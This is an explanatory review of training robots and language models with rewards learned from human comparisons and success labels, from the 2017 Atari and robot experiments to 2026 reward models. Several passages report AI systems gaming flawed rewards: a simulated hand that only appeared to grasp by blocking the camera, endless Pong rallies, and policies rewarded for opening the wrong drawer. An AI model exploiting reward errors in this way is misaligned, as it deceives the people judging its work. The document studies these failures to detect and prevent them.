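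The researchers trained several reward models, usually three, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averaged their rewards. To choose questions, the program sampled ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed the person those on which the models' predictions differed most. This was only a rough way to find useful questions, and in some tasks random questions worked better.

### What the experiments found

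For the standard tasks, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who knew nothing about the method. The contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison, so each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers also repeated the experiments with synthetic labels, using a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, such as running, hopping and balancing a pole, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels worked much better than synthetic ones, apparently because contractors were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The task's own reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful.

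The seven Atari games were harder and needed 5,500 human comparisons each. Agents trained on synthetic labels matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong, and eventually came close to it in Seaquest and Qbert. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved but never matched it. Human labels usually worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse.

Human judgement succeeded most clearly in Enduro, a driving game. The agent scores by passing other cars, which it rarely does by chance at the start. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the car made progress towards passing another, so the reward model learned to reward that progress. The agent trained on this learned reward did better than one trained on the real score with the same type of algorithm, and about as well as DQN. The contractors had in effect shaped the reward without writing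 one, though without the guarantees of potential-based shaping.

The clearest failure was Qbert, where the agent trained on human labels never learned to finish the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Leike and colleagues say in their announcement that the system "failed to work at all" in Qbert and Breakout. The paper reports better results than that for Breakout, where agents trained on synthetic labels reached scores of 20 to 50.

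Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of three or five. Small differences between the results with human and synthetic labels may therefore be due to chance.

The cost was low. Training on one Atari game took about a day and about $25 of computing time. People took roughly five hours to provide 5,000 labels, which would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. They watched clips covering about 0.55% of the agent's 50 million steps.

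Those costs depend on short clips and fast simulation. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) warned that a task like cooking a meal would need more feedback and could be expensive. For a robot learning to make omelettes, each comparison could require cooking and tasting two new omelettes.

### The backflip and other new behaviours

The experiments on the standard tasks show that people can pass on a known goal through comparisons, but they provide little evidence that people can recognise a goal nobody can define. Each task already had a reward function, and the researchers also gave the contractors written rules. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the contractors had to choose the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by the height of the centre. A programmer could have turned this rule into a reward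 quite easily.

Three other experiments come closer to testing the premise:

| Behaviour | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper does backflips | 900, in under an hour | It flips, lands upright and repeats |
| A two-legged robot, Half-Cheetah, moves forward on one leg | 800, in under an hour | It learns to do so |
| A car in Enduro stays level with other cars | About 1,300 | It stays almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes in the background confuse it |

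The backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI. It is good evidence that people can teach a movement they could not easily demonstrate. The researchers also wrote a working reward for the backflip, so it is weaker evidence that nobody could define the movement. Someone could probably have written a reward for the Enduro task too, based on how often cars passed one another.

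The researchers supplied the labels for all three behaviours themselves and judged the results by watching them. Independent judges might have been stricter, although it is easy to see whether a robot lands on its feet or its head.

The researchers found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for the robot tasks. To see how the choice affected learning, they also trained a reward model on the exact total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. Comparisons worked much better for the robot tasks, probably because the sizes of the rewards varied so much. For the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

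Clips also worked better than single frames. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, so making it slightly longer gave more information for little extra time.

### Tests with a hidden score

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks without a reward, but they tested it mostly on tasks that had one. They hid the reward from the agent during training, then used it to measure how well the agent had learned. They also used it to produce thousands of synthetic labels without asking people. With a table-cleaning robot, they could only have asked people whether the result looked good.

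To hide the reward, the researchers also had to remove clues to it from the environments. In many of the robot tasks, an episode ended when the robot fell over, so the agent could infer that falling was important. The researchers replaced these endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from comparisons. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or the game ended. They also blacked out the score, the speedometer in Enduro, and the count of enemy ships in BeamRider.

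The researchers changed the robots' rewards for the opposite reason. The original rewards included a penalty for large torques (turning forces) at the joints. A person can't see torque in a video, so comparisons could not have taught the reward model this penalty. They removed it from both the goal and the measure of success.

That was reasonable for an experiment on learning from video, but the penalty matters on a physical robot, where large forces can damage the machine or hurt someone. People comparing video clips would probably not have noticed that the simulated care robot was pressing too hard on a patient's arm. To teach a robot to be gentle, the designer would have to show people the forces as well, or keep a written penalty for large forces.

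The experiments used simulated robots with simple goals, such as moving to the right or keeping a pole upright. These goals are much simpler than cleaning a table or cooking an egg. The experiments did not test whether a person can judge a cleaned table from clips of one or two seconds, when a missed crumb or an oily patch might not appear until the end of the job.

### The endless rally and the false grasp

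The reward model can be wrong even when every label is right. In one test, Christiano and colleagues used synthetic labels, which ruled out human mistakes, and collected them all at the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies.

An untrained player loses most of its points, so the early clips probably showed many missed balls and few winning shots. A reward model could learn that missing the ball is bad without learning that beating the opponent is good. Leike and colleagues add that when the feedback stops, the agent can exploit the reward model's errors in situations nobody has judged, much as a policy can exploit a success classifier that nobody updates.

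A kitchen robot could fail in the same way. If the early comparisons show only that dropping a cup is worse than holding it, the robot may learn to hold the cup forever. Designers therefore need to keep collecting comparisons and updating the reward model as the policy's behaviour changes, so that people see the rallies and can prefer a winning shot.

In the other failure, OpenAI's researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people who compared the clips preferred this, and the reward model learned their preference correctly. More comparisons from the same camera would have made the mistake worse rather than preventing it.

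The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They left the learning method unchanged. The false grasp is direct evidence against a broad reading of the recognition premise. People could recognise a good grasp from a suitable view, but not from the view they had, so the training favoured whatever they mistook for a good grasp.

### Later studies with robots and people

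After 2017, researchers tried to reduce the number of comparisons needed and to combine comparisons with other information. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games using both demonstrations and comparisons. The two can complement each other when a person can perform the task at least roughly.

The number of comparisons needed was still a serious obstacle for robot arms. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports that PEBBLE, a leading method of the time, needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer. At four seconds each, a person would need almost 28 hours to make them. Researchers had avoided the problem by using synthetic labels, which require a reward function that already works.

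Hejna and Sadigh first trained a reward model on ten other tasks, then adapted it to a new task with a small number of comparisons. For example, a model trained on opening windows should require fewer comparisons for opening doors. In simulation, this reduced the number of comparisons by a factor of 20. But the labels for the ten earlier tasks came from written rewards, so somebody had to write those rewards before the method could save work on a new task.

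They then tried the method with one person, who already knew the benchmarks and taught four simulated tasks, including closing a window and closing a door. Depending on the task, answering all the questions for four policies took between about 22 minutes and an hour, including training time. PEBBLE never learned to close the window from this user's answers. It did better with the door, probably because an arm can close a door just by slamming into it.

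The study also found a problem that doesn't show up with synthetic labels. When a program picks the pair of clips on which its reward models disagree most, the two clips often look identical to a person because the joints differ by only a few degrees. People may therefore be unable to answer the question that is most informative in theory. Hejna and Sadigh let the user skip such pairs and included more pairs chosen at random.

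Three more people joined the first user on one simple task, moving a simulated arm to a target, and each gave 48 answers per policy. The method worked well when at least about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward, and less well below that. This shows that a method that learns from few answers needs them to be fairly accurate, though four people on one task are too few to establish a general threshold.

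Finally, Hejna and Sadigh tested policies on a physical Franka arm. They report human labels only for the simulated tasks, and trained these policies in simulation before transferring them to the arm. The table gives the average distance from the target at the end of an attempt:

| Task | Success meant ending within | Hejna and Sadigh's method | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the first target | 2.5 cm | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
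| Reach the second target | 2.5 cm | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Push a block to the first target | 5 cm | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Push a block to the second target | 5 cm | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

The new method was better every time, but its average error always exceeded the researchers' limit for success. A better reward model would not remove the part of the error that comes from differences between the simulator and the physical arm. These tasks were also far simpler than clearing a table, and a program could have computed their rewards from the position of the arm or block.

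### From robots to language models

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed reward modelling as a general way to train agents. For results too complicated for a person to judge alone, they suggested training other agents to help. Rewards are also hard to write for language tasks, so OpenAI then applied comparisons to language models, first for tasks such as summarising and later for following instructions in general. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model, people ranked several answers to the same request, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the language model on the predicted rewards. The method suits text better than housework, partly because a person can read the whole answer. But a reader who can't check the facts may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, just as people preferred the hand that only seemed to grasp.

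## How physical robots are trained when no reward can be written

### Copying people instead of writing a reward

Household robots have advanced mainly through imitation learning, in which a robot copies people without a written or learned reward. This is the most serious objection to the 2017 argument. Most people can clear a table or scramble an egg, so a developer who wants a robot to do those jobs can record people doing them.

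The usual procedure has four steps:

1. An operator steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the joint angles and the operator's commands.
2. Someone adds an instruction in words, such as "clean up the kitchen".
3. Training adjusts a neural network until it predicts the operator's next commands from the images, the joint angles and the instruction.
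4. The robot carries out the commands that the network predicts, and the network then predicts the next ones.

Researchers call such a network a vision-language-action model. They usually build it from a vision-language model, which already connects words such as "mug" with images of mugs.

Copying people avoids much of the difficulty of writing a reward. Nobody has to decide how to weigh speed against the risk of breaking a dish, because the recordings show how carefully a person handles dishes. No program has to detect grease during training either. But the robot can only copy what its sensors record. If an operator leans over the table, sees a greasy patch that the sensors miss and wipes it again, the recording shows a second wipe with no visible reason.

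### What home robots could do by late 2026

One of the most capable published systems is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that the system can peel vegetables, fold laundry, take out a rubbish bag and operate an espresso machine without further training on each task. It also followed instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. When a person coached it in words, one step at a time, it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer. The researchers could then train a second network on the coaching so that the robot did the job without a coach.

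This is progress in the kitchen, but an air fryer and an espresso machine control their own heat. Scrambling an egg is harder because the robot has to react as the egg sets.

Success rates in ordinary homes are lower than demonstrations suggest. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports results that the California company Figure published in September. Its humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and completed the whole task in 56% of trials. The success rate was 9% for a version trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. These are Figure's own numbers. Because they compare two models, they describe robots under a model's control, and they are good evidence for learning from people.

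Other robots in homes still depend on a person at the controls. 1X's humanoid NEO sells for about $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). A remote-controlled robot that clears a table shows that its arms and hands are good enough for the job, but not that a policy can do it. Recordings of the operator's work could help to train such a policy.

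### Why developers add reinforcement learning

According to *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), when a robot learns by copying demonstrations, its errors compound and it can do no better than the demonstrations.

Suppose a job takes 50 movements and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the job, the robot succeeds in only about 61% of attempts. At 99.9% per movement, it succeeds in about 95%. In practice, one small mistake also makes the next more likely, because it puts the robot in a position that the operators never demonstrated. The robot is also slow, because it copies people who move more slowly when they steer a robot than when they use their own hands.

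Practice can help with both, because the robot learns from its own mistakes. But practice requires a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, so a reward is needed again.

Amin and colleagues, who also work at Physical Intelligence, trained their model π∗0.6 as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
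2. A program converts the label into rewards. Each step costs 1 point, a successful ending adds nothing and a failed ending costs a large fixed amount.
3. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the rest of the return from the camera images and the instruction. For a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps still to go.
4. A program uses these predictions to calculate whether each short stretch of movement helped.
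5. The policy learns to copy all the recorded movements, good and bad, each with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" attached.
6. When the robot works, its policy always receives the positive text.

The calculation in step 4 gives a number called the advantage:

advantage = rewards during the stretch + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps, so the value is −100. The robot spends ten steps picking up a cup, and the prediction falls to 70. The advantage is −10 − 70 + 100 = 20, so the movement helped. If the robot had instead knocked the cup over in those ten steps and the prediction had risen to 130, the advantage would have been −40. The program attaches the positive text when the advantage is above a threshold chosen for the task. It always attaches the positive text to the expert's corrections, on the assumption that experts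 correct mistakes well.

In step 5, the policy still learns by copying. The reward determines which movements the policy will later reproduce. The same reward rule works for folding a shirt or making coffee because a person has already judged whether the attempt succeeded.

### What the success labels achieved

Amin and colleagues started with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then compared the robot's performance before and after it practised. On the two hardest tasks, making a double espresso and folding many kinds of clothing, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except folding the varied clothing. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

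The number of labels was manageable. For folding T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts between them in each of two rounds, with no corrections from an expert. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so all 600 took at most about 33 hours of robot time, or a little over eight hours per robot. Successes per hour rose by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes took more practice, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones per round. Output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

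A stricter experiment tested whether labels could remove a specific fault. The researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down, and they counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers didn't have to write a formula for the collar's position or give new demonstrations.

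The labels are only as good as the standard that people apply. For the espresso, success meant completing every step within 200 seconds without a serious mistake, such as spilling the coffee, but the taste did not count. People also reset the scene between attempts. Amin and colleagues list the resets, the labelling and the corrections as reasons their system is not fully autonomous.

The newer π0.7 weakens the case for reinforcement learning, but it still depends on human judgement. On tasks such as making espresso, it matches the specialised models that had practised, without practising each task itself. Like its predecessors, it learns by predicting recorded actions, but the recordings include failures and clumsy attempts. Ai and colleagues say that naive training on such a mixture would average good and bad methods. People therefore rated the quality of each attempt from 1 to 5 and marked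 the stretches that contained mistakes, and a program recorded how long the attempt took. These labels became part of the model's instructions, so a user can ask for fast work of the highest quality without mistakes.

Some of π0.7's training data also came from robots that had improved through reinforcement learning, so its success doesn't show that demonstrations alone are enough. People still scored the robots' work, even though nobody wrote a reward for cleaning a kitchen.

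### How a vision-language model scores an attempt

Researchers would like a vision-language model to do this scoring. The model receives the written instruction and frames from a video of the attempt, and it outputs a score that the learning algorithm uses as the reward.

*RoboReward* uses a scale with five levels and judges only how the scene looks at the end. Here is the scale with an invented example, for the instruction "put the cup in the sink":

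| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No success | The cup is where it started |
| 2 | Minimal progress | The cup is slightly nearer the sink |
| 3 | Partial completion, with a major requirement or several requirements missing | The cup is on the counter beside the sink |
| 4 | Near completion, with one minor requirement missing | The cup is in the sink, but the gripper is still holding it |
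| 5 | Perfect completion | The cup is in the sink and the gripper has let go |

To learn this scale, a model needs examples of failure, but most public robot recordings show successes. The researchers turned some successes into failures by changing the instruction paired with a video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos off before the task was finished. Other AI models wrote the new instructions and checked the scores. The resulting training set had about 45,000 examples, including real failures from another collection.

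The researchers then tested 22 models, including two of their own, on 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot, and measured each model's average distance from the correct score. RoboReward 8B, the larger of their two, had the smallest error, at 0.665 levels. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.691, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 came 11th at 0.906, and the last model had an error of 1.607. All of these models date from 2025 or the very start of 2026, so the ranking is weak evidence about the strongest models now.

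A person confirmed every score in the test, but GPT-5 mini had helped produce the scores, and the person saw its reasoning while checking them. This may have helped GPT-5 mini reach second place. Errors also varied widely between collections of recordings, which the averages don't show. RoboReward 8B was off by 0.1 levels on one collection and by 1.39 on another, of a two-armed robot.

For the physical trials, a robot arm practised two tasks it had not seen before, each for 6,000 steps. The person gave 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

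| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, the gap between the person and RoboReward could be due to chance, especially for the drawer. It is much harder to explain by chance why both did better than Gemini with the toy monkey.

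Some of Gemini's mistakes would be obvious to a person. It gave a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it. It also gave a 5 when the gripper was still holding the toy above the towel. When asked to describe the video in which the drawer stayed closed, Gemini correctly listed the objects on the table. But it also said that the gripper grasped the handle and pulled, a detail that a reward model has to get right and that the video does not clearly show.

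### Progress scores and yes-or-no scores

Before choosing the five-level scale, the researchers compared it with two alternatives in simulation. They trained one reward model to classify attempts as successes or failures, one to score progress on five levels and one to score it on a continuous scale. Robots learned much faster from either kind of progress score than from the first model's success-or-failure labels. But they also learned quickly from the simulator's own success-or-failure labels, which were always right.

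So a yes-or-no reward can be slow when it is learned, but it isn't necessarily slow otherwise. The learned one is probably slow because its errors are larger than a progress score's. If a cup stops at the edge of the sink, a wrong yes gives the failed attempt the full reward, while a progress score that is one level too high gives it a 4 instead of a 3. Progress scores also distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, but that probably mattered less here, because the simulator's yes-or-no record doesn't distinguish between failures either.

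Later work also supports rewarding progress. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three reward models from the same vision-language model. One estimates progress from 0 to 1, one detects whether the task is complete, and one identifies which of two frames is closer to the goal. All three improved simulated robots that had first learned by imitation, and the progress model helped most. On four physical tasks, the researchers used the progress model's scores to weight the demonstrations a robot learned from, and this worked better than ordinary imitation.

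Progress scores were calculated from each frame's position in the video, so no human had to assign them. A frame 30% of the way through a successful video has a progress of 0.3. This method is easy but crude, because it counts a ten-second pause as progress. After training, the model picked the correct value out of 11 only 13.9% of the time, up from 13.1%, and came within 0.2 of it 50.6% of the time, up from 42%. A reward can apparently be quite inaccurate and still help, at least when the robot can already roughly do the task.

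Another way to get frequent rewards is to calculate them from the success labels. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, add a reward at every step that depends on where that step has occurred before:

added reward = λ × log(frequency in successful attempts / frequency in failed attempts)

λ sets the size of the added reward, and a limit keeps any single value from becoming too large. If a certain grip occurs in 30% of successes and 10% of failures, the logarithm is about 1.1 and the grip gets a bonus. If the percentages are reversed, it gets an equal penalty. A physical robot never repeats a movement exactly, so a network learns to tell steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones, and the ratio is calculated from its output.

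Tsao and colleagues prove that the added reward doesn't make the learned policy succeed less often, provided that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Kitchens don't meet this condition, but the method also worked on physical robots. It made training about twice as fast for an earlier Physical Intelligence model. But it still relies on correct success labels, which it doesn't produce itself.

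### Robometer's comparisons

Progress is hard to define for a failed attempt. If a robot lifts a marker, carries it most of the way to a pen holder and drops it, nobody can say exactly how much progress it has made. But anyone can say that a successful attempt was better. *Robometer* therefore combines progress scores with comparisons between whole attempts, much as the 2017 method did, except that a program generates the comparisons from existing recordings. It does so in three ways:

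- It pairs a success with a failure, or a better attempt with a worse one, at the same task.
- It pairs attempts at different tasks and shows only one instruction. The attempt that matches the instruction is the better one.
- It plays part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The forward version is the better one.

The training data include over a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people. To test whether the comparisons helped, the researchers measured how well different versions ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. A version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and also adding recordings of failures raised it to 0.64.

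On a physical arm, 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's scores raised success on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward. Robometer also determined when each attempt was over, so people only had to reset the scene. The researchers report that the arm learned to avoid mistakes such as moving the wrong object.

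### When success and the wrong result rise together

The drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, described earlier, had a different outcome. The simulated robot had to open the middle drawer, and before training it did so in about 17% of attempts and opened the upper one in 14%. The researchers trained it with several rewards, repeated each training at least three times and measured the change in percentage points:

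| Reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's progress score, used as its developers recommend | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of the drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last increase in wrong drawers is small enough to be due to chance. The simulator's record therefore raised only success, while the learned rewards raised both success and wrong drawers. The physical arm showed the same pattern.

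When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one. It apparently detected that a drawer was opening but not which drawer the instruction named. The two studies may disagree about wrong objects because some pairs of objects look very different, whereas the drawers differ only in position.

Robometer scored the right drawer slightly higher on average, at 0.64 compared with 0.61 for the wrong one. But the difference matters little, because both scores are compared mainly with the much lower scores of the many failures.

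Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula. If training raises the score but penalises large departures from the starting policy, the ideal result is:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(k × score)

The number k is larger when the penalty is weaker. With invented scores and k = 2, the calculation looks like this:

| Outcome | Old share | Score | exp(2 × score) | Old share × exp(2 × score) | New share |
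|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failures | 69% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

The average score before training is 0.38. Both drawers score above it, so both become more common and the other failures become less common. In general, for small values of k, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it competes with.

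Stronger training can lower the success rate if the wrong drawer has the highest score. Suppose the wrong drawer scores 0.8 and the right one 0.75. Success rises from 17% to 43% at k = 5, then falls to 31% at k = 20 and 9% at k = 50, because by then the robot opens the wrong drawer most of the time. A developer who stopped at k = 5 would see a large improvement and might conclude that the reward was sound. Luo and colleagues also observed the later decline in a restricted form of training with one particular algorithm, where success fell in both runs and the robot opened the wrong drawer more often.

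### Predicting the fault before training

The rule needs only attempts by the untrained policy, so Luo and colleagues could use it to make predictions. They tested it on a second simulated task, in which a robot had to put a bright red cube on a block while another cube lay nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so each time it stacked the decoy, it left the red cube unstacked. Stacking the decoy would therefore become more common only if it scored higher than stacking the red cube.

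The reward model Robometer was harmful or very useful depending on where two cubes lay. It gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was, so the researchers predicted trouble when the decoy was there. Wrong stacks did rise in that arrangement, from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 88% and 84%.

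The researchers turned the rule into a check that a developer can run before training:

1. Let the starting policy attempt the task between about 120 and 500 times.
2. Sort the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they compete with.

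The check predicted the result correctly in all nine cases tested, and seven of those predictions were made before training. It also takes much less work than a training run, which used 5,040 attempts. A program can do the sorting in a simulator, and a person can do it for a physical robot by watching the videos.

### Removing the reward for moving the wrong object

Once the check fails, training more gently only slows the problem down. It works better to redraw each attempt, as described earlier, with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its starting position, so that opening the wrong drawer looks like achieving nothing.

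In the invented example, this might lower the score for the wrong drawer from 0.75 to 0.2. With k = 2, the wrong drawer's share would then fall from 14% to 10%, and success would rise to 40%. In the simulated drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong drawers rose by 1.9 points, close to the results with the simulator's own record. In the cube arrangement that had caused trouble, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

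Giving no reward whenever another object moved was a simpler remedy, but it failed on the drawers because successful attempts often nudged neighbouring drawers. Redrawing the images without resetting the objects made no difference, which confirms that the resetting was what mattered.

The repair needs no human labels, but it assumes that the instruction names everything the robot should move. That is true of "open the middle drawer", but "clear the table" doesn't name any of the objects on the table, so a program that put all unnamed objects back would undo the job.

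The check is easier to use in a kitchen, because a person can sort a few hundred videos of a robot clearing tables. But they have to know which failures to look for. Luo and colleagues knew in advance that the robot might open the wrong drawer. Someone who sorted the videos only by whether the table was bare would count it as a success when the robot took away a guest's unfinished meal.
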